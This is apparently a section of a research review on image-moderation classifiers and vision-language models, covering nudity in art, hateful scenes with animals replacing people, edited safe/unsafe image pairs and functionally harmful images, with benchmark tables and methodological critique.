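Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also flagged only 72.16% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general, not better at distinguishing art from pornography.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that someone took NudeNet's flags and discarded about a quarter of them at random, so that it flagged 72.2% of the pornography too. The share of flags that remains is 72.2 ÷ 95.8, or 0.754, and NudeNet would then flag

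removed art: 34.7% × 0.754 ≈ 26.2%

WikiArt nudes: 8.0% × 0.754 ≈ 6.0%

Private Detector did slightly better on the removed art than discarding flags at random would have, by about seven pictures, and slightly worse on the WikiArt nudes. Random discarding requires no understanding of art, so a low false positive rate on art is impressive only if the classifier still catches most of the pornography.

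All three classifiers flagged a larger share of the removed art than of the WikiArt nudes. One likely reason is that 67% of the removed works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. Such a photograph may be art because of its purpose, which may not be visible in the picture. The labels are also open to dispute. Meta's current exception covers photographs of paintings and sculptures, but apparently not nude photographs that are themselves art, so a flag that counts as a false positive under the researchers' labels could be correct under Meta's rule.

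The three classifiers disagreed on 83 of the 143 removed works. All three flagged five of the others and passed the remaining 55. The five flagged works were no more explicit than the 55, but the bodies in them tended to be more central, with fewer artistic elements around them. On WikiArt, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, which fits the bias against women that Leu and colleagues found in LAION's detector.

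The artist's style seemed to matter too. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 works by the Russian painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only three of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. False positive rates were also higher for older art. OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8% of female nudes from before 1800, compared with 20.6% of those from 2000 onwards. Older nudes may look more like photographs, but the pictures also differ in pose and subject, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of style.

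Further training solved only part of the problem. After Riccio and colleagues trained each classifier on more WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography, all three became more than 95% accurate on held-out images from both sets. But on the removed art, NudeNet passed about as many works as before, OpenNSFW2 improved a little, and Private Detector got much worse, passing 57.9% instead of 78.5%. The researchers suggest that the image alone may not contain enough information to separate this art from pornography.

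Another possible explanation is that the extra training taught the classifiers a new shortcut, treating paintings as safe and photographs as unsafe. WikiArt consists largely of paintings, while the pornography came from Reddit, where most of it was probably photographic, so a classifier could do very well on both sets by following this rule. The rule would fail on the removed art, much of which was photographic.

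The researchers then tried CLIP without training it further. They compared each image's embedding with those of ten phrases, five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity". With all ten phrases, CLIP passed 84.7% of the removed art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and flagged 82.8% of the pornography.

CLIP's leniency does not fully explain why it flagged less of the removed art than NudeNet. Randomly discarding enough of NudeNet's flags to match CLIP's 82.8% on pornography would still leave about 30% of the removed art flagged, roughly twice CLIP's 15.3%. But the pornography that CLIP missed suggests that it did not classify images by purpose either. None of those pictures showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP may have learned to associate that look with art, although pornographers can use it too.

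## Do detectors recognize a hateful scene when animals replace the people?

The cat version of the pavement scene contains no people, and the choice of cats is not itself insulting, so a detector has to find the insult in the kneeling, the laughter, and the hat and coat. In many other hateful pictures the choice of animal is the insult, as when a cartoonist draws an ethnic group as rats. A detector could catch many rat cartoons by learning which animals racists compare to which groups, but that knowledge would not help it recognize the insult in the cat scene.

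### Rats, octopuses and the Knin cartoon

The Nazi propaganda film *Der ewige Jude* has a notorious sequence that compares Jews to rats that carry disease and devour resources, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Propagandists of the period also drew the supposed Jewish conspiracy as an octopus with its tentacles around the globe. In a cartoon that the museum dates to the early 1940s, the octopus is Winston Churchill with a Star of David above his head, which makes the cartoon an attack on Jews as well as on Britain.

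A more recent cartoon identified its target less directly. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerns a video posted by a Croatian Facebook page in December 2021. Someone had edited Disney's "The Pied Piper" to set it in Knin, a Croatian town, which is full of rats. The piper leads the rats into a tractor, which disappears, and everyone else lives happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs, but its details allude to them. Croatian forces retook Knin in 1995 in an operation that drove out ethnic Serbs, some of whom fled on tractors. The piper comes from the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb song, and the rats sing about a Serbian leader from the Second World War.

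Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers found no violation in about 40 decisions, and an automatic system then rejected a further report because reviewers had already cleared the video so often. After the Board took up the case, Meta decided the video violated the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. Meta later decided the video violated the letter too.

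The reviewers may have understood the video. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy without judging intent, and the Oversight Board concluded that they took this to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. A detector that passes such a picture may likewise have recognized the comparison but classified it as outside the rule. Much of the meaning can also lie outside the drawing. A still frame of rats following a piper would not convey the comparison without the town's name, the song or the tractor.

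The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers that implicit references count. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Negative stereotypes of African Americans* (2024), the Board later repeated this advice, and Meta reported implementing part of it. Similar pictures still stayed up. In the Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024), a Facebook comment showed a caricature of a Jewish man holding a music box labeled "media", with a monkey labeled "BLM" (for Black Lives Matter) on his shoulder. Meta left it up until the Board raised the appeal. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy now prohibits dehumanizing comparisons "in written or visual form". Its examples include comparisons between Black people and apes, Jewish people and rats, and Muslim people and pigs.

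Putting an animal on a written list does not settle how software should treat it. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) describes two posts that used monkey emojis as a racist insult. Meta's automated systems flagged both as possible violations, then classified one as harmless and took no action on the other because they could not identify its language. Meta says that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals. The Board found that the monkey emoji most often accompanies videos of monkeys, memes and light-hearted pranks, which is a reason for caution. Meta also uses large language models to recheck posts, but mainly those already marked for removal, so this step can correct false alarms but can't catch what the first classifier missed.

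AI video generators have made such scenes easy to produce. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* describes TikTok videos that use monkeys to stereotype Black people, including one that shows an Atlanta restaurant full of monkeys. The OECD's *AI-Generated TikTok Videos Spread Sexist and Racist Stereotypes* (2026) records viral clips in which fruit and vegetables, rather than animals, act out the stereotypes.

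### Five detectors and 4,370 pictures

*AnimalFarm*, which supplied the Q16 scores for a matched pair in the first section, is the first systematic test of how detectors handle such scenes. Chu and colleagues used five characters: cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs and LABUBU, a collectible toy monster with a humanlike body and a wide, toothy mouth. They obtained the scenes in two ways:

1. They collected 792 images from a political board on the website 4chan and kept the 35 that two reviewers both judged to show a hateful scene that did not depend mainly on text. They described each scene in words, put one of the five characters in place of the people, and gave the description to eight image generators in English and Chinese.
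2. They took 30 hateful images of people from Wikimedia Commons and had image generators replace the people with each character. Seven generators did this in a single edit. Three did it in a conversation, with a second request to change the characters' poses while keeping the hateful elements.

Annotators labeled every result. The researchers then ran five detectors on 4,370 images of non-human characters that the annotators had judged hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 are general-purpose VLMs. The other two detectors are Q16 and the guard model LlavaGuard. All except Q16, which takes no instructions, received the same written definition of hate. The table gives the percentage of images each detector flagged.

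| Detector | All images | Cat | Rabbit | Fox | Pig | LABUBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 69.3% | 74.2% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.7% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Q16 | 57.0% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% | 37.1% | 52.2% | 53.1% |
| LlavaGuard | 28.0% | 20.3% | 26.5% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 40.5% |

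Chu and colleagues used the same scenes for every character, so a detector that responded only to the degrading treatment should score about the same for each one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini came fairly close to this. Q16 detected 66% of the pig images but only 40% of the cat images. Negative associations with an animal don't explain such gaps well, because foxes also have negative associations and Q16 did no better on them than on rabbits. Four of the five detectors did best on LABUBU, possibly because it looks the most human.

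None of the detectors reached these figures by flagging animals in general. In a separate test, Chu and colleagues added 3,650 harmless pictures of the same characters. The false-positive rates, calculated from the published recall and F1, were a little over 1% for Q16 and less than 0.5% for each of the VLMs. But the harmless pictures showed everyday, positive or neutral scenes that were not matched to the hateful ones, so the test can't show whether a detector would flag a cat version of the scene in which the neighbors clean the pavement together.

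Every detector missed 10.4% of the hateful images, or about 450. If their misses had been unrelated, far fewer images would have escaped all five:

0.261 × 0.323 × 0.430 × 0.575 × 0.720 ≈ 0.015

The detectors therefore tended to fail on the same images, partly because the 4,370 images came from only 65 scenes, an average of 67 per scene. A stereotype that is hard to recognize in one version of a scene may be hard to recognize in dozens of others.

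The small number of scenes also makes the percentages less precise than they look. If the 4,370 images were unrelated, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 73.9% would be about 1.3 percentage points. If GPT-5.5 always got either every version of a scene right or every version wrong, the images would amount to only 65 observations, and the margin would be about 11 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Some groups also have very little coverage. For example, only one of the 30 Wikimedia images targeted Muslims.

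The choice of characters also limits the results. Of the five, only pigs appear in *Hateful Conduct*'s list of examples, which pairs them with Muslim people. The five don't include rats or apes, although Chu and colleagues motivate their study with rats in Nazi propaganda and monkeys on TikTok. Their test suits the cat cartoon, but it doesn't measure how well the same detectors recognize a picture in which the animal itself is the slur.

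### The same scenes with people in them

A recall of 28% means little if the detector would have missed the original scenes too. Chu and colleagues therefore ran the detectors on the 30 Wikimedia images before any editing. Two commercial services, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition, flagged none of the 30, so the researchers rightly left them out of the main test. The next table compares the other five detectors on the originals and on the single-edit versions.

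| Detector | Original images of people | Edited images with other characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% |

All five detectors did worse on the edited images. Chu and colleagues warn against comparing recall across different sets of images, which is a concern here because there were only 30 originals. Q16 flagged 24 of them, so its true rate on similar images could plausibly be between about 63% and 90%, which includes its 65.8% rate on the edited versions.

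GPT-5.5 flagged all 30 originals, so its 76.6% recall on the edited images is also its retention rate. It lost about a quarter of its correct verdicts when other characters replaced the people. LlavaGuard's loss is harder to measure exactly but was probably larger. The written definition of hate can't fully explain LlavaGuard's poor score on the animals, because LlavaGuard flagged 70% of the originals using the same definition.

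The edits may have changed more than the characters. An image generator had to redraw at least part of each picture, which could have smoothed away an old poster's texture or made a prop less distinct. To separate these effects, the researchers would need the same generators to redraw the scenes with people still in them. They had some pictures like this by accident, because Gemini 2.5 Flash drew humans or humanlike figures in about half of the edits that asked for LABUBU, and the scenes could still be hateful. Chu and colleagues excluded images of human characters from the detection test, but running the detectors on them would have given a rough idea of how much the redrawing mattered.

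The scenes from 4chan have no baseline with human subjects. More than half of the 4,370 images came from these scenes, and every detector did worst on them. LlavaGuard flagged 19.3% and GPT-5.5 flagged 70.6%. Some of these scenes may be hard to recognize as hateful even with people in them, so the overall figures in the first table can't measure how much replacing people with animals reduces detection.

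### Which parts of the picture affected the score

To find out why detectors missed some images, Chu and colleagues examined pairs in which the detector flagged the human version but passed the version with another character. For Q16, they mapped how information from each part of the picture reached the final score. In the human versions, the map highlighted stereotyped features, such as the exaggerated lips of a blackface caricature. When another character replaced the person, those features were still visible but had much less influence on the score. When a cat replaced the person in an anti-Asian caricature, the score fell from 0.734 to 0.342, and the map showed a weaker response around the face, though a patch of background still stood out.

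For LlavaGuard they used a more direct method. They divided each picture into an 8-by-8 grid, covered one square at a time with gray and measured

contribution = log P(hateful), whole picture − log P(hateful), square covered

If covering the mouth lowered the probability from 0.88 to 0.60, the mouth's contribution would be log(0.88 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.38. A negative contribution means that hiding the square raised the probability that the model would call the picture hateful. In one pair, LlavaGuard gave the human version a probability of 0.881 and the cat version 0.377. The area around the person's face, including the exaggerated lips, contributed positively. The cat's face contributed little or negatively, so it may have counted as evidence that the picture was harmless.

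One possible reason is the training data. Q16 used rated images from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) describe as photographic in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) counts 962 negative and 712 positive images among them. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, started from the same database and added images from web searches. Cats acting out racist stereotypes were probably rare in both collections, so both detectors would have had few examples from which to learn that a caricatured mouth matters on an animal. Claude Haiku also did poorly, though, and its training data are not public.

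The findings are limited because Chu and colleagues chose pairs in which a detector flagged the human version and passed the animal version, so its score had to fall in every pair. Maps for pairs that the detector classified correctly both times would have been a useful comparison. If the face lost influence in those pairs too, that loss could not explain the errors. The researchers say that their selected pairs don't establish a common cause for all the failures.

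They then tested whether CLIP, the encoder that Q16 uses, still responds to the stereotype when the subject is a cat. They gave CLIP different words and mapped which parts of one hateful cat picture matched each word. "Watermelon", part of a racist stereotype in that picture, matched the correct area. "Thick lips" matched the cat's exaggerated mouth, while "cat" and "cute animal" matched nearby parts of the face. It may be that CLIP preserves the stereotyped details but Q16 fails to use them in its final comparison, which reduces the whole embedding to a single verdict.

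This is plausible but far from proven. CLIP only has to recognize what is depicted to find a watermelon, and it would presumably also find one in a harmless picture of a cat eating fruit. The researchers also specified in their queries what CLIP should look for, whereas a detector has to pick out the detail unprompted. A stronger test would be to train a small classifier on CLIP's unchanged embeddings to separate hateful animal scenes from closely matched harmless ones. When Qu and colleagues did something similar with hidden symbols, the classifier did little better than guessing, which suggests that the embeddings had lost most of the necessary information. Without that experiment for animal scenes, it is hard to know whether Q16 fails to use the information or never receives it in a usable form.

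### Dependence on human figures, or ambiguous pictures?

Chu and colleagues suggest that detectors depend on human figures. Some of the animal pictures may also be less clearly hateful than the originals, in which case it is reasonable for a detector not to flag them.

The labels can't rule this out, because the annotators saw the human version of the scene or read its description before judging each picture. Their instructions required recognizable hateful cues in the generated picture itself, but someone who has just seen a racist caricature will notice traces of it in a picture of a cat more easily than someone who hasn't. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people recognize the hate without such help.

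The annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images, which sounds decisive. But they judged nearly everything hateful, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance, compares the two rates of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance ≈ 1 − 0.040 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 0.56

That is moderate agreement. Most disputes were over ambiguous cues such as colors and clothing, and few were over nooses or slave markets.

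The annotators' verdicts also varied with the character. In the single-edit task, they judged 82.8% of the cat pictures hateful, 86.1% of the foxes, 88.5% of the rabbits, 93.4% of the pigs and 94.9% of the LABUBUs. LlavaGuard's recall in the first table rises in the same order. The detection test excluded the pictures the annotators had rejected, but the remaining cat pictures may have included more borderline cases. If so, the pictures themselves would explain part of LlavaGuard's apparent weakness with cats.

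Ambiguity can't explain most of LlavaGuard's misses, however. GPT-5.5 flagged 73.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 28.0%, so GPT-5.5 flagged and LlavaGuard missed at least 45.9% of the images, which is almost two-thirds of LlavaGuard's misses. GPT-5.5 hardly ever flagged a harmless animal picture, so these images very probably contained enough evidence of hate for a better detector to find. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 flagged at least 55% of the images that Claude Haiku missed and at least 39% of those that Q16 missed. Detection also improved sharply when Chu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each scene with people instead of animals before judging it, a method covered in a later section.

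GPT-5.5's misses are more open to dispute. At least one other detector flagged about 60% of them, though Q16 might have been responding to something else in the picture. GPT-5.5 may also have recognized a stereotype but judged that the definition of hate did not cover it, as the reviewers of the Knin cartoon apparently did with Meta's policy. The researchers could have checked by asking it which group each picture was about. A more basic test for the roughly 450 images that no detector flagged would be to show them to people who have never seen the originals.

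## Do detectors notice the detail or purpose that makes an image harmful?

The animal scenes tested whether a detector gives the same result when the picture changes but the insult remains. The 1,510 pairs that Helbling and colleagues built test sensitivity. In each pair, an edit removes only the harm, so the detector's result should change.

### Removing one detail

The unsafe half of each pair came from the image collection behind the guard model LlavaGuard, which includes written reasons why each picture breaks its policy. A largely automatic process produced the safe half:

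1. A language model used the policy, the written reason and a caption to write a short instruction for removing the offending detail.
2. An image editor, FLUX Kontext, carried out the instruction four times with different random starting points.
3. GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions about each result. Some concerned things that should have changed, and others concerned things that should have stayed the same. In one case the editor had needlessly altered a flag, so the program rejected the edit.
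4. If all four edits failed, the program tried a new instruction, up to three times in all. The researchers then looked at the edits that had passed.

The questions were about concrete things, such as whether an object was present. A question like "Is this image safe?" would have relied on the ability the researchers wanted to test. They edited unsafe images into safe ones, and never the reverse, because most unsafe images have a single offending feature, and removing it gave more realistic results than adding one.

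Only about 22% of the edits passed both checks, so the pairs probably overrepresent harms that an editor can remove in one step, such as a weapon or blood, relative to harms that involve a whole scene.

Eight VLMs then judged each image separately, given the relevant policy. The table compares their results on the pairs with those on a balanced sample of ordinary LlavaGuard images. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

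| Model | Accuracy: ordinary set | Accuracy: pairs | Recall: ordinary set | Recall: pairs | False positives: ordinary set | False positives: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75.3% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 22% | 22% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.3% | 67.1% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 70.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% | 13% | 13% |
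| InternVL3 (8B) | 67.9% | 64.3% | 46.8% | 37.1% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 66.9% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 10% | 13% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 62.5% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 7% | 5% |

Accuracy fell for all eight models, and none exceeded 76% on either set, where guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show that, apart from GPT-4o, the models flagged the edited images about as often as ordinary safe images, or less often. Their accuracy fell because they missed more of the unsafe images, which were unedited. The unsafe images in the pairs may be harder, perhaps because their harm more often depends on one small detail.

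The comparison with the ordinary set is therefore weak evidence about sensitivity, and the results within each pair are more useful. The most common error by far was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe and then by swapping the two labels. Judging by its recall and false positive rate, GPT-4o got both images right in between 26% and 39% of the pairs, while random guessing would average 25%. Even Gemma 3 (4B), the most accurate model, got both right in at most 64% of the pairs.

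Even a model that notices every detail could make many "both safe" errors if its cut-off for flagging images is too high. Helbling and colleagues tested this by varying the cut-off for four of the open models. The pairs were generally harder to classify than the ordinary images at every setting, so a poorly chosen cut-off doesn't fully explain the errors.

### When two embeddings are nearly the same

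Another possible cause is the encoder. Helbling and colleagues used the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5 to measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two images in each pair. For comparison, they paired ordinary images with the most similar images of the opposite label. The edited pairs had more similar embeddings on average than these pairs, and LLaVA made more errors on the pairs with the highest similarity.

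The geometry explains why similar embeddings are a problem for a classifier like Q16, which computes a weighted sum. If two embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

and their scores can differ by at most the length of the weight list times that distance. With a similarity of 0.80, the distance is 0.63. With a similarity of 0.98, it is 0.20, so the largest possible difference in score is less than a third as big. The classifier can still separate the two images, but only if its weights depend strongly on the few features that changed.

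The link between similarity and errors is a correlation, and small changes to an image are harder for any system to notice. LLaVA also lost the least accuracy of the eight models on the pairs, although the similarity scores came from its own encoder. Similar embeddings probably contribute to the errors, but the experiment can't show how many they cause.

### Newer models on similar tests

GPT-4o was released in 2024 and LLaVA 1.5 in 2023, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. Newer tests of the same kind mostly pair an image with a user's request, so they measure image moderation less directly.

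*GuardianBench* (2026) uses 1,512 pairs of instructions for AI systems that act in physical surroundings. Both instructions in a pair apply to the same scene, but one is safe to carry out there and the other is unsafe. GPT-5.2 judged 96.9% of the safe instructions correctly, but it got both instructions right in only 15.7% of the pairs. It judged both instructions safe in more than 80% of the pairs, which was also the most common error in the older models. It scored below chance on the pairs because it so rarely called an instruction unsafe. This shows a strong tendency to approve, but the model may still recognize some of the dangers it approves.

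In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,181 image-request pairs. They then removed or replaced the evidence of harm in either the text or the image, producing 903 edited images. A model passed only if it warned or refused in the unsafe version and helped in the safe one. The success rate ranged from 30.4% to 58.4%.

Models with low scores had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate, responded to 77.9% of the unsafe originals as unsafe and then relaxed in 74.9% of those cases once the evidence was gone:

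0.779 × 0.749 ≈ 0.58

Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, a model from ByteDance, stopped treating the image as dangerous in 96.4% of such cases, but it had recognized the danger in only 37.0% of the originals. Claude's main weakness, by contrast, was that it often kept treating images as dangerous after the reason for caution was gone. Both models are older than today's leading ones, and neither test shows how well the newest models would do on edited images alone.

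### Harm that lies in what an image is for

An editor can remove a knife from a picture, but some harmful images contain nothing so easy to point to. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, study images that are harmful because of what they help people do. They call this functional visual harm and distinguish five ways in which an image can cause it:

| What the image does | Example |
|---|---|
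| Helps someone carry out a harmful act | A hospital-style chart that tells people with serious symptoms to stay at home |
| Fabricates evidence | A laboratory certificate that passes water whose measurements exceed the stated limits |
| Imitates an interface | A trading-app screen that demands a payment before it will release a withdrawal |
| Borrows authority | A hospital-branded poster that recommends a home regimen in place of cancer treatment |
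| Persuades | A cartoon bedtime poster that promotes sleeping pills to children |

A detector that reports only what the images show would find a chart, a certificate, a screen and two posters. To recognize that the certificate is false, it has to read a measurement, compare it with the limit and detect that the word "pass" contradicts both.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 669 requests for such images with the help of GPT-5.4 and sent them to eleven image generators, which refused 2.45% of them on average. For the detector test, they sampled 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and added 200 harmless guides, documents, interfaces and similar images as controls.

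| Detector | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) with a general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0% |

The first five are specialized guard models, and each missed more than half of the harmful images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate, so its verdicts were almost no help in identifying this kind of harm. GPT-5.4 did best but still missed 187 of the 500 harmful images.

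A detector that raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 wrongly flagged images per million harmless ones. The harmless images showed everyday, educational and administrative subjects and were not edited versions of the harmful ones, so a detector might pass them because of their subject, without checking whether the claims in a document agree. A stricter sensitivity test would pair the false certificate with one whose measurements fall within the limits.

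### Meaning supplied by text

Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the image, and 43.0% when also given the request that had produced it. It raised no false alarms in either case. The request can supply information that the image lacks. For example, a picture of a bank message might look like an ordinary record until the request shows that someone wants it for fraud.

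The requests had clear harmful aims, and Llama Guard 4 may have flagged many of them from the wording alone, so its improvement does not show that it understood the images better. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for the requests without images. In Kiela and colleagues' hateful memes, by contrast, a detector had to combine the caption with the picture.

The result also has limited use outside image generators. A company that runs a generator has the user's request, but a platform usually receives only the finished image, perhaps with a caption that hides its purpose. Even with the request, Llama Guard 4 missed 57% of the harmful images.

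The words in an image are only part of what makes it effective. Five people rated 100 of the images against plain-text versions of the same content, judging how well each would serve the harmful purpose. They gave the images higher ratings for all five functions, especially for fabricated evidence and imitation interfaces. The layout of a certificate helps people believe it, so a detector that extracted only the text would miss some of the harm. However, the layout alone can't show that a certificate is false.

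### Three reasons for a missed image

A detector could label the photograph of the pavement scene "safe" for three different reasons. It may not have detected that the man is kneeling or what he is wearing. It may have detected the clothing, the kneeling and the laughter, but not that together they show a humiliation. Or it may have recognized the humiliation but applied a policy that prohibits only nudity and bloodshed.

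If the detector is a vision-language model (VLM), a tester can question it about an image, such as one of a crowd subjecting a kneeling man to religious humiliation. "Is anyone kneeling?" checks whether the model noticed the detail, and "What is the crowd doing to him?" checks whether it knows what the detail means. The tester can then ask for a verdict under a rule that plainly prohibits religious humiliation, to check whether the original policy was the problem. The answers are imperfect evidence because a leading question can make the model notice something it would otherwise have missed.

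Li and Liu asked their eleven models for reports of this kind and graded them from 0 to 100, with half credit for partly correct answers. On these tasks, the models were better at identifying evidence than at interpreting it. They averaged 71.1 for identifying the relevant visual evidence and 71.4 for the relevant text, but only 43.6 for explaining how the two were related and 51.1 for choosing the right response.

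These reports may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded them, and its grades for the evidence matched human grades in 84.3% of cases. A model may also describe a danger correctly and then ignore it. Doubao chose the right level of caution 51.1% of the time when asked for a report, but only 31.0% when answering the user directly.

The edited pairs provide similar but less direct evidence. GPT-4o filtered the edits by answering concrete questions about them, and people accepted 77% of the edits it approved, so it could evidently check many specific details when told what to look for. Yet as a detector it missed 61% of the unsafe originals. Because the filter examined only edited images, its results don't show which details GPT-4o noticed in the originals it missed.

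Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, examined three open VLMs to find where inside the model a detail affects the verdict. In their image test, the question stays the same while the picture changes. For example, a model might be asked "Can I serve these to someone with a peanut allergy?" about each of two pictures of food, one safe and one unsafe. The researchers copied the model's internal numbers for the edited region from the safe run into the unsafe one and checked whether the verdict moved towards "safe".

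Copying the numbers at the edited region shifted the verdict in the early layers but had almost no effect in later ones. Copying the numbers at the last position of the input, where the model forms its answer, shifted the verdict from about two-thirds of the way through two of the models and a little over halfway through the third. So when a model judged a pair correctly, information about the detail had reached that position. The experiment can't show where the information was lost in the other pairs, because the researchers could trace only those a model had judged correctly, which were 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 image pairs for the three models.

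They also tested whether a simple program could read the model's verdict from that last position. At the layer where copying began to work, the program ranked a picture the model called safe above one it called unsafe at least 94% of the time. When they used the correct labels instead, the figure leveled off at 75% to 82% in the later layers. So when a model is wrong, its internal signal at that point is usually wrong too. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues note that a correct judgment might still exist elsewhere in the model.

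Gaps in the policy can't explain all the misses in the functional-harm test. ShieldGemma 2, Shieldstral, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 all received the same policy, which explicitly covered fraud, forgery and dangerous medical advice. GPT-5.4 flagged 62.6% of the images and Shieldstral flagged 44.0%, so GPT-5.4 caught harm that Shieldstral missed in at least 18.6% of the images. GPT-5.4's recall rose to 90.8% in a procedure that checked specific conditions one by one, which suggests that it was able to recognize many of the harmful images it had missed. Its role in writing the requests may have given it some advantage over the other detectors.

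Coverage matters more in another test. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares human labels for 1,500 generated images with the verdicts of ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition. The table covers the two commercial services. The ranking score is the probability that a service gives a harmful image a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

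| Harm | OpenAI recall | OpenAI ranking score | Rekognition recall | Rekognition ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% | 0.94 | 63.4% | 0.81 |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 0.92 | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 0.95 | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| Hate | 4.3% | 0.49 | 6.8% | 0.53 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.47 | 0% | 0.49 |

OpenAI's service had a precision of at least 93% for violence, sexual content and self-harm. It missed 85% of the self-harm images but usually scored them above the harmless ones (its ranking score was 0.95), so a lower cut-off would have caught many more. A cut-off that is too high is a fourth reason for missed images, and the easiest to fix.

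Changing the cut-off would not have helped much with stereotypes, because every ranking score, including ShieldGemma's 0.46, was close to guessing. But OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used each detector's highest score in any category. The result is therefore strong evidence that these services don't catch stereotypes, but only weak evidence about whether they could recognize them.

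The labels for hate and stereotypes are also less certain. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.6 for both, compared with 0.85 for violence. For example, they disagreed about a rally with British flags because a flag alone is not hateful and they interpreted the rest of the scene differently. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so people from other backgrounds might have labeled some images differently.

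A detector's output may not change even when the policy clearly determines whether an image is allowed. When Piao and colleagues gave LlavaGuard a policy that permitted every picture in their edited set, it still flagged about half of them. Under their strictest policy, none of the eleven models in their main comparison matched the F1 of about 0.74 that flagging every picture would have given.

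## Which methods bring detectors closer to judging meaning?

Developers can try to fix these failures by training a detector on different examples, or by changing the steps that lead to its verdict without retraining it. Researchers have tested both approaches, and some of the gains are large. A method may give a detector an ability that carries over to new styles and new kinds of harm, or it may only fill one gap that its designers already knew about. Both can produce the same scores, so telling them apart requires checking how closely each test resembled the training or the instructions.

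### Wider training data

Qu and colleagues made PerspectiveVision by training LLaVA further on 80% of *UnsafeBench*, about 8,100 web and AI-generated images. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Each training example had an image, a prompt that defined several categories of harm, and the correct answer. The researchers shuffled the categories and dropped some at random. They also paired unsafe images with prompts that listed only irrelevant categories, and changed the correct answer to "safe". For a picture of a stabbing, the correct answer might be "unsafe" when the prompt listed violence and "safe" when it listed only spam and health. A model can't get both answers right by memorizing which pictures are unsafe, so it has to use the list.

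For comparison, the researchers trained two kinds of classifier on CLIP's embeddings. One computes a weighted sum for each category, and the other adjusts the embeddings of short phrases, as Q16 does. The table gives F1 scores on the rest of the benchmark and on five outside collections.

| Test images | CLIP, weighted sums | CLIP, adjusted phrases | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
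| Held-out benchmark images | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.717 |
| Socio-Moral Image Database | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's AI-generated images | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's images | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
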